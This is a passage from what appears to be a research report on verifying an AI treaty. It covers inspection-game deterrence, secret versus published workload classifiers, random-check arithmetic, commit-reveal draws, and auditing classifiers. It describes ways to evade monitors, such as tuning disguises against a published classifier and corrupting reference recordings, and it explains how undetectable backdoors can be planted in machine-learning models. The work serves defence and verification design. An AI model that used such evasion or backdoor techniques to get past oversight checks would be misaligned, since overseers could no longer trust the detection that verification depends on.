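In this formula, p is the chance that the state is penalized, which is lower than the chance of an alarm. If a detector flags 43% of secret training runs but other governments act on only 40% of those alarms, p is about 17% and the state cheats. Detection also has to come in time. *Timely inspection and deterrence* models agreements with a "critical time", the longest a violation can go undetected before inspections have failed in their purpose. For a secret training run, that might be the time it takes to finish the model.

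False alarms make deterrence harder because they reduce the value of complying. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, include their cost. If a complying state has a chance a of a false accusation that costs it F, it complies when

p ≥ (G + aF)/(G + S).

With F = 0.5, a 10% chance of a false accusation raises the limit from 20% to 21%, and an 80% chance raises it to 28%. Lowering the classifier's threshold therefore helps deterrence only if each percentage point it adds to the chance of a false accusation raises p by more than F/(G + S) percentage points, which is 0.1 here.

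Inspectors can only guess at G and S, which differ between states. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, recall that IAEA administrators once wanted a single detection probability for states with different incentives. The statistician Carl Bennett said the administrators were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem".

### When hiding a detector's strength helps

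An inspecting side might have either a strong detector, which catches 43% of secret training, or a weak one, which catches 2%. (The 43% is the lower figure from Rahman and Tajdari's test of a refitted classifier, and the 2% is invented.) Suppose a state cheats only if the chance of detection is below 20%. If it knows which detector the inspectors have, it complies when the detector is strong and cheats when the detector is weak. If it thinks the two are equally likely, it expects a 22.5% chance of detection, so it complies in both cases.

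| Chance that the detector is strong | Detection rate the state expects | Result if its strength is secret | Result if its strength is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14.3% | Neither detector deters | Only the strong one deters |
| 50% | 22.5% | Both deter | Only the strong one deters |
| 70% | 30.7% | Both deter | Only the strong one deters |

Secrecy lets a weak detector deter cheating as long as the state thinks there is at least a 44% chance that the detector is strong. Below that, secrecy doesn't help a weak detector and stops a strong one from deterring cheating.

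This calculation is about hiding the detector's detection rate, not its parameters. Publishing the 43% rate doesn't help anyone evade the detector, but publishing the parameters might lower that rate. An inspecting side with a strong detector could therefore publish the rate and keep the parameters secret.

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares school exams with police patrols to study a similar choice, whether to reveal where a rule is enforced. Suppose 10 police cars each cover one mile of a 100-mile road, and drivers slow down wherever they think the chance of a fine is at least 20%. If the police hide the cars' positions, the chance is 10% everywhere and drivers speed on the whole road. If the police announce the positions, drivers slow down on those 10 miles. With 25 cars, hiding them works better, because a 25% chance of a fine slows drivers on the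 whole road.

Lazear concludes that schools should tell students who find learning difficult exactly what an exwill cover, and be less specific with more able students. If the exam is vague, struggling students might give up on the whole subject, much as drivers speed along the whole road when 10 police cars are hidden on it.

The police with 10 cars can do better still by revealing only some of what they know. If they announce that all 10 are somewhere in the first 50 miles, the chance of a fine there is 20%, so drivers slow down on half the road.

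| Police cars | Miles obeyed if positions are secret | If exact positions are public | If only the 50-mile stretch is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| 25 | 100 | 25 | 50 |

Hernández and Neeman (2022), in *How Bayesian Persuasion Can Help Reduce Illegal Parking*, study this kind of partial disclosure in general. They ask how best to divide enforcement between places and what to tell people about it, when people respond only to the average level of enforcement that a message implies.

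The method suits parking enforcement better than treaties, because someone who wants to park near home has little use for an unpatrolled street across town. But a government that controls 100 data centres can put its secret training run in whichever one has the weakest checks, so deterring it at 50 of them may achieve almost nothing. Partial disclosure would help more if the unprotected sites were too small for the prohibited run.

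### Why silence can look like weakness

A government may reasonably suspect that a rival with a strong detector would reveal its strength, and that a silent rival probably has a weak one. Suppose a state is deterred from cheating if it expects a detection rate of at least 20%, and there are five equally likely detectors, with rates of 2%, 12%, 22%, 32% and 43%. If all their owners stay silent, the expected rate is 22.2% and all five deter. But if the owner of the 43% detector always reveals its rate, perhaps in case the state's limit is higher than 20%, the expected rate for a silent owner falls to 17%, which no longer deters. The owners of the 32% and 22% detectors then have to reveal their rates too in order to deter cheating, and only the two weakest remain secret.

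The usual reply is that even the owner of a strong detector may stay silent, because a demonstration can reveal the method. But silence deters cheating only if the state thinks such owners often stay silent. With the original two detectors, equally likely to be strong or weak, it must think that at least 78% of them would.

Military planners have the same problem. Green and Long begin *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy life on Earth if anyone attacks, but doesn't tell anyone in time to deter an attack. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), they argue that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if they could duplicate it and the rival might be unable to counter it.

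By these criteria, an inspecting side should be more willing to reveal a detector that it can replace within weeks than one that depends on a single discovery. It should also be more willing to reveal a detector that measures something physically hard to disguise. A classifier that a cheater could defeat after a few days of practice on its own chips is a poor candidate for disclosure.

States can also reveal what a system does without revealing how it works. In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, Holmes (2020) gives the example of a navy that could convince its rivals that its anti-ship missile hits ships at a certain range, yet keep the technical data secret. Holmes also warns that appearances can mislead. In the late Cold War, Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles and guns on deck, while American ships had better technology but carried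 their missiles inside the hull. Governments therefore have good reason to distrust a demonstration staged by a rival.

A blind trial would be more convincing. A neutral laboratory could record 100 disguised training runs and mix them with recordings of permitted work. The inspecting side would run its detector on the recordings in a closed room and give the laboratory its verdicts. The laboratory would publish only the number of disguised runs the detector caught and the false alarm rate. If the detector caught 43 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would be roughly 33% to 53%, well above the 20% limit. If it caught 8 of only 20, the interval would be about 19% to 64%, which extends just below the limit, so the state might still doubt that the detector was good enough.

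Publishing a verdict for each recording would be riskier, since a cheater could see which disguises had worked. The inspecting side could pick easy disguises for the trial, and the inspected state would probably hold back its best ones. Even a neutral laboratory can test only the disguises it has thought of, so the result may not do much to deter a government that has a better one.

### Announcing the rate but not the draw

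Besides choosing what to reveal about its detector, the inspecting side can announce how often it will inspect and commit to doing so, which game theorists call inspector leadership. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, based the idea on the fact that the inspector can openly announce a random inspection plan, while the other side can't openly threaten to cheat because it has promised to comply.

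To see why an announcement can help, suppose that an inspection costs the inspecting side 1, catches half of violations, and saves the inspecting side 20 for each violation caught. The state's limit is still 20%. If the inspecting side makes no commitment and expects the state to comply, it saves money by not inspecting. The state can predict this, so it cheats. In the stable result, inspectors check 40% of the time, which puts the chance of detection at the state's limit (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20). The state cheats 10% of the time, which makes the expected saving from an inspection equal to its cost (0.1 × 0.5 × 20 = 1).

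If the inspecting side instead commits to checking slightly more than 40% of the time, the state's best response is never to cheat. The inspecting side does almost the same number of inspections but no longer suffers any violations. *Putting the Other Side "On Notice" Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control* (Kilgour and Brams, 1992) reaches the same conclusion with a more detailed model, in which announcing the commitment generally benefits both sides. The commitment deters cheating only if a single inspection is likely enough to detect a violation. In the example above, if an inspection caught a violation less than 20% of the time, even inspecting every time wouldn't deter the state.

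A more general theorem supports the idea. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) proves that a player who can commit to a random strategy does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game where both players choose at the same time.

As with the IAEA's random inspections, the inspecting side announces only the probabilities, not the outcome of the draw, because a state that knew the inspection dates could cheat between visits. In Avenhaus and Okada's version, the inspector also publishes the rule that decides which measurements raise an alarm, and they write that various international safeguards systems work this way. Because they let the state choose the violation that is hardest to detect under the published rule, p has to be the detection rate against a cheater who has read it. For a workload classifier, this is the rate for the exposed version,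 which was as low as 6% in Rahman and Tajdari's white-box round.

If the number of inspections is fixed, a state that sees each visit can also work out when none are left. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) shows that, under inspector leadership, such a state complies while any visits remain and cheats once they run out. The table applies his formula to 12 monthly periods, assuming that S is four times G and that a visit always detects a violation committed that month.

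| Visits in the year | Chance that they run out before the last month |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 4 | 10% |

Inspectors could avoid this by making a separate draw each month with a 20% chance of a visit. A visit in March would then not change the chance of one in April, and the state would never have a safe month. This takes an average of 2.4 visits a year, fewer than the three that, according to the table, leave a 22% chance of cheating. But the inspectorate would need enough staff and money for a year in which the draws produced six or seven visits.

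The best inspection timing doesn't always depend on how tempted the state is. In one of Avenhaus and Krieger's examples, inspectors make one surprise visit a year, at the end of the first, second or third quarter, and do a full check at the end of the year. Their best plan is to choose among the three surprise dates with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. A violation that starts at the beginning of any of the first three quarters then lasts about 1.83 quarters on average before inspectors find it. The state complies if the penalty is more than 1.83 times what it gains per quarter of cheating. The plan is the same whatever the penalty and the gain, so inspectors can announce it without estimating either.

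A commitment to frequent inspections is hardest to maintain when it deters cheating, because a finance ministry will ask why it is paying for so many inspections that find nothing. A treaty could address this by fixing a minimum inspection rate and funding it in advance. *Commitment versus Flexibility* points out that committing has drawbacks as well as benefits, since an enforcer may not be able to make its commitment depend on how much cheating occurs. A minimum rate is a reasonable compromise because it leaves inspectors free to do more if they become suspicious.

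### What people do when they don't know the odds

All these calculations assume that a state averages over its uncertainty and compares the result with its limit. Most of the experimental evidence on whether people do this comes from tax games. In the typical design, as Choo, Fonseca and Myles (2014) describe it, university students receive an income and decide how much to declare. The experimenter sets the tax rate, the fine and the chance of an audit, and may or may not tell the students these values.

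The results for uncertain audit rates are mixed. Spicer and Thomas reported in 1982 that students evaded less tax when the audit probability was higher, but this relationship weakened as their information about the probability became less precise. Alm and colleagues found in 1992 that uncertainty about the audit rate increased compliance, but only when participants believed their evasion wouldn't affect government spending.

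*Ambiguity in criminal punishment* tested changes in both known and ambiguous probabilities, in an experiment framed to participants as being about tax. When participants knew the probabilities, the standard model explained well how they responded to a change. This supports publishing a detection rate, because the inspecting side can then better predict what improving the detector will achieve.

Uncertainty about other people's behavior had a clearer benefit. Tan and Yim (2011), in *Can Strategic Uncertainty Help Deter Tax Evasion?*, told participants the maximum number of audits instead of a fixed audit rate. The chance of an audit then depended on what everyone else did. For example, if an office can do two audits and picks from the people who report low incomes, each of them is certain to be audited if there are two and has a 25% chance if there are eight. This rule deterred cheating better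 than a flat rate when participants were very uncertain about what the others would do. A treaty with only two members would create much less of this uncertainty than a tax system.

Outside the laboratory, people's beliefs can be far from the truth. Choo, Fonseca and Myles (2016) write that most taxpayers don't know the audit rate and that uneducated guesses are often wrong by a factor of ten. A government with an intelligence service should guess better, but it could still badly misjudge a detector it has never seen.

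Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds, would make secrecy a stronger deterrent. Suppose a government knows only that the detection rate is either 2% or 43%. If it gives the higher rate a weight w, it acts as if the rate were 0.43w + 0.02(1 − w). This is 22.5% with equal weights and 30.7% for a cautious government with w = 0.7. A government that likes to gamble might have w = 0.4, which gives 18.4%, and it would cheat. The deterrent effect of secrecy can therefore depend on the temperament of a government's leaders.

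A government's overconfidence is less likely to undermine deterrence if a strong detector's detection rate is published. The government may believe that its engineers can disguise training better than anyone the detector has faced, and so discount the rate. If the published rate is 43%, it can halve that figure and still expect a rate above the 20% limit. If it relies on its own estimate of 22.5%, a cut of only 12% brings the figure below the limit.

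The most serious problem for a weak detector that relies on secrecy is probably that the state can learn about it by testing it. Suppose the state tries its disguise on a small training run that the treaty permits, so an alarm brings no penalty, and suppose inspectors would ask about any alarm. If they ask nothing, the state's estimate of the chance that the detector is strong falls from 50% to 37% (0.57/(0.57 + 0.98)). After this one trial, the state expects a detection rate of about 17% instead of 22.5%, which is too low to deter it.

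Tax experiments suggest that people learn from weak checks. Kasper and Alm varied the share of undeclared income that an audit found, then observed participants' later compliance. Effective audits increased compliance and ineffective ones reduced it. People who had been relatively compliant responded most strongly. An inspection that misses a violation may therefore do more harm than no inspection.

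Some changes after an audit don't come from learning, though. *Tax compliance after an audit* (2022) notes that some researchers attribute falls in compliance after laboratory audits to participants misjudging the probability of another audit. They may feel safe just after an audit even when the chance hasn't changed. If officials made the same mistake, a published reminder that there is a new draw every month might help.

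Students in laboratory experiments risk small sums and decide alone, whereas a decision to break an AI treaty would involve ministers, engineers and intelligence officers, who could correct or reinforce each other's errors. The experiments are better evidence that uncertainty can change behaviour in either direction than of how a particular government would respond. An inspecting side that can prove its detector is well above the limit has less need to predict that response, while one with a weak detector has to hope that the other government is cautious and never gets to test the detector without risk.

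## Published rules combined with secret random checks

An inspecting side can publish the sensor, features, parameters and threshold, and keep secret only which machines it will check and when. The inspected state can then audit the whole classifier, and the secret is as easy to replace as a cipher key if it leaks. But a cheater can practise on an exact copy of the classifier, which lowers the detection rate, and the random checks have to make up for that.

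### A published formula for choosing chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention already combines a public rule with a random draw. Under its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), inspectors must select ordinary chemical plants at random, using stated weighting factors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, gives the full calculation in its *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011). Inspectors were still using this method in 2022 (OPCW, 2023).

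Each plant site gets a score:

N^1.5 × M × G × P × A.

N is the number of relevant plants on the site, M depends on how much they produce, and G depends on what they make. P is 7 if the site makes certain chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, and 1 otherwise. A is 1, or lower if inspectors have visited in the past ten years. A small site with one plant can score 1, while a site with four plants and the most relevant products can score 8 × 3 × 7 × 7 = 1,176. The second site is much more likely to be inspected, but part of each site's chance doesn't depend on its score, so any site can be inspected.

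*Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gülay and Forman, 2015) reports that the OPCW planned 169 inspections among 4,278 of these sites for 2015, or about 4%. Staff freeze the data before the Director-General runs the selection program, which makes it harder for anyone to adjust a site's record to suit the result.

An AI treaty shouldn't copy the chemical inspectors' notice period of at least 120 hours, because a data centre could stop a training run and clear its machines in far less time. It also shouldn't copy the factor A, which falls to 0.1 in the year after a visit, because a cheater who reads the formula knows which sites have just become safer for cheating.

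### How many checks it takes

Suppose a cheater misuses a share f of its machines, and the classifier has a detection rate of d per check. A random check lands on a misused machine with probability f and then flags it with probability d, so it catches something with probability fd. It catches nothing with probability 1 − fd. If n checks are independent, the chance that they all catch nothing is (1 − fd)^n, and the chance of at least one detection is

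1 − (1 − fd)^n.

To reach a chance C of at least one detection, inspectors need

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − fd).

For C = 95%, this is roughly 3/(fd). The table uses a perfect classifier and two of Rahman and Tajdari's rates, 43% for a refitted classifier and 6% for an exposed one.

| Detection rate per check | Checks for a 95% chance, 5% of machines misused | Checks for a 95% chance, 1% misused | Checks for a 20% chance, 5% misused |
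|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 299 | 5 |
| 43% | 138 | 696 | 11 |
| 6% | 998 | 4,992 | 75 |

The last column is included because a 20% chance of detection was enough to deter the state in the previous section's examples. Even the exposed classifier reaches that chance with 75 checks, if the formula's assumptions hold.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a way for clients to audit AI training and inference that relies on the same arithmetic. If someone tampers with 100 of the 1,000 blocks of a computation and the client rechecks 10 at random, the client has about a 65% chance of noticing.

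Inspectors need 59 perfect checks whether a country has 10,000 chips or a million, as long as the cheater misuses 5% of them. But a given training run needs a fixed number of chips, so the share it uses shrinks as the fleet grows. A run on 5,000 chips uses 5% of a fleet of 100,000 but only 0.5% of a fleet of a million, where inspectors would need about 600 perfect checks.

Inspectors can save some checks by never visiting the same machine twice. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) compares this to drawing balls from an urn without putting them back. In a fleet of 100 machines with 5 misused, inspectors then need 45 perfect checks, instead of 59, for a 95% chance of finding at least one misused machine. The saving disappears in large fleets, and the operator learns that every machine already checked is safe to misuse. Drawing from the whole fleet each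 time is probably worth the extra checks.

The formula also ignores false alarms. With a false alarm rate of 3%, the 138 checks in the table would produce about three correct alarms and four false ones. The 998 checks with the exposed classifier would produce about the same number of correct alarms but 28 false ones. Inspectors therefore need a more reliable way to follow up each alarm, and the cost of the follow-ups may limit the number of checks more than the cost of the checks does.

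### When one disguise beats every check

The assumption that fails most easily is that the misses are independent. A detection rate of 43% could mean that each check of a disguised machine has a 43% chance of success. It could also mean that the classifier always catches 43% of disguises and never catches the other 57%. If the cheater uses a single disguise on all its machines, the chance of at least one detection in the second case is

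0.43 × (1 − 0.95^n),

which can never exceed 43%.

| Checks | Chance of detection if misses are independent | Chance if the disguise always works or always fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 17% |
| 59 | 72% | 41% |
| 138 | 95% | 43% |
| 998 | Almost 100% | 43% |

A cheater with a copy of the published classifier could test ways of disguising a workload and discard any that the classifier detects. The detection rate for the disguise it finally uses might then be zero, in which case adding more random checks would not increase the chance of catching it.

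Real classifiers can behave in this all-or-nothing way. Kimpson fitted one to Gargiulo and Kulp's undisguised recordings and ran it on three new recordings in which a chip did training and inference side by side. It flagged every window of two recordings and no windows of the third. The average detection rate was 67%, but inspectors could have checked every window of the third run without an alarm. When he refitted the classifier with Gargiulo and Kulp's disguised recordings added, it caught all three runs, but it also flagged every window in which the chip was processing prompts for ordinary inference. False alarms, like missed detections, can therefore share a cause.

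A cheater needs to get past only one part of a verification system, so Baker and colleagues estimate that the whole system detects a violation about as well as its weakest part. Stronger checks elsewhere therefore wouldn't make up for a weak one. Inspectors need a different kind of check on the same machines, one that doesn't fail for the same reason.

The random draw could choose the kind of check as well as the machine. Suppose one check in ten is a thorough inspection, in which inspectors read the code and always recognise training, and the rest rely on a classifier that the cheater's disguise always defeats. Only the thorough inspections can then catch the cheater. If 5% of machines are misused, a 95% chance of detection takes 598 checks, of which about 60 are thorough. That is about the same as the 59 perfect checks in the first table.

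The published classifier still slows a cheater's training, because the cheater can't tell when a check is coming and so has to keep the disguise running all the time.

### A draw that neither side can steer

If the inspecting side alone chooses which machines to inspect, the inspected state may suspect its rival of picking the ones it most wants to spy on. If the inspected state chooses, it can leave out the machines it is misusing. If each side names a number and the sum selects a machine, whoever goes second can determine which machine is selected.

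Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *An authenticated and secure accounting system for international emissions trading*, solve this problem for inspections of factories in a carbon market. The country and the inspectors each commit to a number before either sees the other's. A version for 10,000 machines would work like this:

1. The two sides freeze a numbered list of the machines, from 0 to 9,999.
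2. Each side secretly picks a random number in that range.
3. Each publishes a commitment computed from its number, its own name and a long random string.
4. Once both commitments are public, each side reveals its number and string, and the other checks that they match the commitment.
5. They add the two numbers and keep the last four digits. If the numbers are 7,312 and 4,905, the sum is 12,217 and they check machine 2,217.

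The two sides repeat this for each machine they want to check. The result is random as long as one side picks at random, because every machine is then equally likely whatever the other number is. Without the random string in step 3, the other side could try all 10,000 numbers and see which one fits the commitment. The name stops one side from copying the other's commitment and later its number. Copying would make every sum even, so half the machines could never be picked.

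Both sides learn the result of the random draw at the same time, which gives the inspected state some warning. How much warning is safe depends on how quickly that state can remove the evidence. In *Verification Without a Treaty*, Patton and Podvig (2025) describe a state that promises to keep 200 of its 300 missile silos empty and regularly shows a randomly chosen empty one to commercial satellites. They would make the draw one day ahead, because removing the warheads takes at least several hours and removing the missile takes several more. Shorter notice would be safer, since both steps could be finished within a day. Workload checks would need much shorter notice than silo checks, because an operator can stop a program in seconds.

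An older method can avoid warning the inspected state which site will be checked. In *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981), a divorced couple decide who gets the car, and one of them learns the result before the other. Inspectors could adapt this by committing to a secret number and then asking the state to announce one of its own. The sum of the two numbers determines the site, and only the inspectors can work it out. They reveal their number when they arrive, so the state can confirm that they went to the right site.

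Inspectors could also draw the random checks after the recordings are made. The meters would run all the time and publish a commitment to each hour's recording, and the draw would then decide which recordings the inspectors open. The operator couldn't alter a recording after the commitment, and nobody could steal the list of checks in advance because it wouldn't exist yet. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2018) proposes a similar plan for declarations of nuclear weapons sites. A state commits to the details of every site at the start and opens the entries one at a time, possibly in random order.

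### If one side refuses to reveal its number

Whoever reveals their number last can work out the result first, and may refuse to reveal the number if the result is unwelcome. Refusing is very useful to a cheater if the only consequence is a new draw. Suppose a cheater misuses 5% of its machines and each draw selects 59 machines. The first draw has a 5% chance of missing all the misused machines. If the cheater can reject ten draws, the chance that at least one of the eleven draws misses them all rises to 42%.

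In Blum's protocol, the couple sign their messages so that a judge can force either of them to finish, but rival governments have no such judge. *Commit-Reveal²* (Lee and Gee, 2025) discusses remedies for blockchains, which are shared databases with no central owner. Participants pay a deposit before they join, though it is hard to imagine a deposit large enough to worry a government hiding a major training run. Lee and Gee also add a preliminary round that randomizes the order in which participants reveal their numbers. This helps when there are many participants, but with only two, each would still go last about half the time.

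A third remedy lets anyone recover the missing number through a long computation that extra computers can't speed up much. Refusing to reveal the number then delays the draw without changing it. Lee and Gee warn that these delay functions can add cost and complexity. Unless the recordings already exist, the delay also has to be too short for the cheater to clean up its machines.

A treaty could avoid special mathematics by fixing the consequence of each refusal in advance. The inspected state would reveal its number first, and if it refused, the inspectors would choose the machines themselves. If the inspectors refused, they would lose that check and get no new draw. Neither side would then gain much by refusing. The inspectors might falsely claim that the state had stayed silent, so both sides would have to post their numbers where third parties could see them.

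The two sides could also use a random number that neither produces. Patton and Podvig suggest the EuroMillions lottery or a public service at the University of Chile that derives its numbers partly from earthquake signals and data on Santiago's public transport. Neither government would have a number to withhold, but each would have to believe that the other couldn't control the source or see the number early.

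### Checking declared work instead of looking for training

The published rule could instead be a signature check like the one Scher and Thiergart describe, under which a machine may do only the work its operator has declared. Kimpson tested this rule in November 2026 with a program fitted only to recordings of a chip doing declared work, which consisted of sitting idle, reading prompts and writing answers. None of the recordings showed training, so the inspecting side had no collection of disguised training examples to keep secret.

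The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows of hidden training, for each of five kinds of disguise, in 23.4 hours of current recorded from one H200. To test it as a continuous monitor, Kimpson embedded 192 training episodes, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, in ordinary inference. He excluded four that the recording had cut short, and the monitor detected the other 188 with a median delay of 3 seconds. In 47 cases, an alarm was already on when the episode began.

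The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the chip was idle for most of that time and did inference for only about 28 minutes, so the false alarm rate during inference could be as high as six an hour.

The check needs one set of recordings to fit the program and another to set the threshold, and both sets, which together form its reference, have to be right. When Kimpson left idle time out of both sets, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which inspectors would notice. When he left it out of only the first set, the idle recordings in the second pushed the threshold above the scores that hidden training produced. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarms on declared work, which looked like a good result. More checks would not have helped, because all the misses had the same cause.

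An operator can also cause this failure deliberately by training during the recording. Picking the reference at random from a longer recording wouldn't prevent it, since the sample would contain roughly the same share of training, and a 5% share can be enough. He concludes that inspectors must make the recordings under conditions that prevent the operator from training. They also need several sessions, because a short reference from a single day flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days.

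Inspectors can test the monitor by giving it known training workloads. The working version flagged all of them, while the accidentally broken one flagged only 0.17%. A deliberately corrupted monitor may still flag undisguised training, so the test has to include training that is hidden nearly as well as the cheater's. Keeping the choice of test secret until the reference is complete would help stop the operator from corrupting the recordings just enough to pass.

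No operator in the study tuned its behaviour to the detector, which matters a great deal if the treaty publishes the features and the threshold. Hidden training scored between about 0.66 and 0.71, against a threshold of 0.629, so an operator who could practise against the threshold might need to lower its score only slightly to avoid detection. Kimpson also didn't test LoRA mixed with inference, the disguise that most reduced detection in the two earlier studies.

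Honest operators must do more under the declared-work rule than they would under a ban on training. The monitor's alarm was on for 99.8% of the time that the chip did harmless non-AI work, because nobody had declared that work. Kimpson used one small model on one chip, but a company that runs hundreds of models would have to declare and record many more kinds of work.

### What has to stay secret, and for how long

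| Design | What the inspecting side must hide | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Secret classifier | Parameters, threshold and evasion examples | As long as that version is in use, probably months |
| Published classifier, draw before the check | Which machines are next | From the draw until the measurement, ideally minutes |
| Published classifier, draw after the recording | Its own random number | Until both sides have committed |
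| Published declared-work check | The hidden training it will use to test the monitor | Until the reference is complete |

The last design also needs one of the two kinds of random draw if inspectors don't monitor every machine. They could constantly monitor all the machines that send easy-to-collect chip readings, and would then need to choose only the thorough inspections at random.

A short-lived secret is easier to protect, but unlike a secret classifier, it does little against a disguise that runs all the time. Publishing the rules also doesn't remove every long-lived secret, because the meters still need private keys to sign their recordings. An operator who stole a key could replace a recording of training with a harmless one before the draw.

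## Auditing the detector and holding its secret parts

The inspected state fears that a sealed detector in its data centre sends out more than verdicts, and the inspecting side fears that somebody has rigged it to ignore certain machines. The UK government faced the same problem in its research on checking nuclear warheads. It wants both sides to approve all inspection equipment, which must follow an agreed specification, be unable to acquire sensitive information and do only the agreed tasks.

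A classifier could break the last rule without any change to the hardware. Suppose American engineers fit one classifier for use in both the United States and China. Chinese officials would want to be sure it doesn't overlook training runs with a mark known only to those engineers. If the United States used a private classifier only on Chinese machines, the officials might instead fear a hidden rule that flags a kind of permitted work to give American inspectors an excuse to look at it.

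### What reading the classifier can miss

Researchers call a hidden rule like this a backdoor and the mark that activates it a trigger. Reading every parameter might not reveal a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest builder can plant backdoors that no practical test will find.

The paper's first method works on any classifier. It adds a backdoor, a rule that changes the answer if the input contains a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. An auditor who can run the classifier but not read it would have to forge a signature to find even one input that the backdoor affects. Seeing a few signed inputs wouldn't help the auditor sign a new one.

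This trick may be hard to use with a power recording. A common kind of digital signature is 512 bits long, and Kimpson's classifier takes only 25 features per window, so each feature would have to carry about 20 exact bits. Noise in the current probe would probably scramble them. Rounding each feature to three digits would leave room for only about 250 bits in total, though Rahman and Tajdari's 166 features would leave room for much more.

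In the second method, the builder runs the agreed fitting program on the agreed examples but picks the program's random starting numbers dishonestly. For two simple kinds of classifier, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even an auditor who sees the parameters, the examples and the random numbers can't tell in any reasonable time whether there is a backdoor. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are as hard as researchers think. They don't cover random forests, but fitting a forest also uses random numbers, so a similar attack may be possible.

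Later work offers partial defences. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied an auditor who sees one input at a time and must decide whether it is the trigger. For decision trees, they found a defence that takes no longer than running the tree once. It assumes that the trigger is random and that every possible input is equally likely, which isn't true of power recordings. A treaty cheater would also choose the trigger, and they note that a builder who can do so could too easily plant an undetectable backdoor.

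Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, tried to remove backdoors without finding them. In one example, a program that adds numbers gets 15% of sums wrong. To add x and y, a user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results. The program never receives x and y together, so it can't target that pair for a wrong answer. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The approach works for a classifier only if the correct labels follow a fairly simple pattern, such as a shallow decision tree, and it is unclear whether the difference between training and other workloads is that simple.

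If the builder can tamper only with the labels on the examples, the fitting program has to learn the trigger from those labels, and an auditor can learn it the same way. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an auditor with full access to the model, and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the builder used, can reconstruct the hidden rule. The proof doesn't cover backdoors planted through random numbers or written directly into the parameters. An auditor may also struggle to find any examples of a trigger that the cheater rarely uses.

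### Fitting the classifier together

The two governments can flip coins jointly to generate the random numbers used in fitting, as they would to choose machines for inspection, so that the builder doesn't choose them. They would agree on the fitting program and the examples, and each would fit the classifier on its own computers. If the two resulting files are identical, neither side has tampered with the fitting.

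The files might differ for innocent reasons, because computers don't all round fractions in the same way. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by fitting XGBoost, another classifier made of decision trees, with fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of binary places. The fixed-point version's accuracy stayed within 1% of the standard version's.

If both governments fit the classifier, both know it. Melissaris and colleagues offer a way for one party to fit it in private and prove that it did so correctly. That party commits to the examples and the finished classifier, then gives a zero-knowledge proof that the agreed program turns the committed examples into the committed classifier. The proof shows that this is true without revealing anything else.

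For a random forest of 64 trees and 16 features, the proof took 5.5 minutes with about 16,000 examples and 26 minutes with about 262,000. Rahman and Tajdari's forest has 400 trees and ten times as many features, so a proof for it might take hours, which is acceptable for something that happens every few months. The published comparison leaves out the time for bagging, the random choice of examples for each tree. Under a treaty, the proof would have to cover bagging too, because a builder could tamper with the random numbers used in that step.

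The proof also doesn't show that the examples are labeled honestly. A builder could label some of its own training runs as inference, and the agreed program would learn from the false labels. Goldwasser and colleagues made a related point in 2022, that proofs of fitting give much better protection to a client who needs only computing power than to one who also relies on the builder's expertise. Someone still has to decide which features and examples to use.

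### Approving the examples

The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, maintains a Central Analytical Database of measurements that help chemists identify substances. Experts in a Validation Group evaluate new entries, the Director-General forwards the group's lists, and the Executive Council, on which governments sit, decides whether to approve them. OPCW's *Lists of Newly Validated Data on Non-scheduled Chemicals* (2025) sets out these steps. Removing an entry also requires a Council decision, as OPCW's *Lists of Approved Data Recommended for Removal* (2025) shows.

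Governments nominate the experts, who must submit a CV but don't have to work for one of the organisation's designated laboratories. Members therefore have some influence over the technical work as well as the final vote. An AI treaty could use the same arrangement for a library of labelled recordings, with experts from both sides checking that the labels are correct.

The procedure would be slow for a classifier. In July 2025 the Council considered lists from expert meetings held in September 2024 and April 2025, so approval took between three and ten months (OPCW, 2025). The experts had also found about 350 data sets that they had evaluated but not yet sent for approval (OPCW, 2025). An inspecting side that wanted to refit its classifier every few months could let the experts approve routine additions and have governments vote only on changes to the rules.

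Secret examples of disguised training don't fit this procedure well. If a council of governments has to approve each one, the inspected state will probably see the list. A treaty could put permitted workloads and well-known disguises in the shared library and leave the rest to a few reviewers.

### Trials on fresh recordings

A neutral laboratory can test a secret classifier in a blind trial and publish only the totals, without relying on the builder's account of how the classifier was fitted. The result means little if the builder has already seen the test recordings.

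*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) considers companies that want to certify an AI model without showing it to the auditor. It shows that a company that knows the test data can prepare its training data so that the model does well in the audit and badly afterwards. In one case, a model scored over 99% in the audit and under 30% on new samples of the same kind. Six of the nine published certification schemes examined in the paper were at least partly vulnerable.

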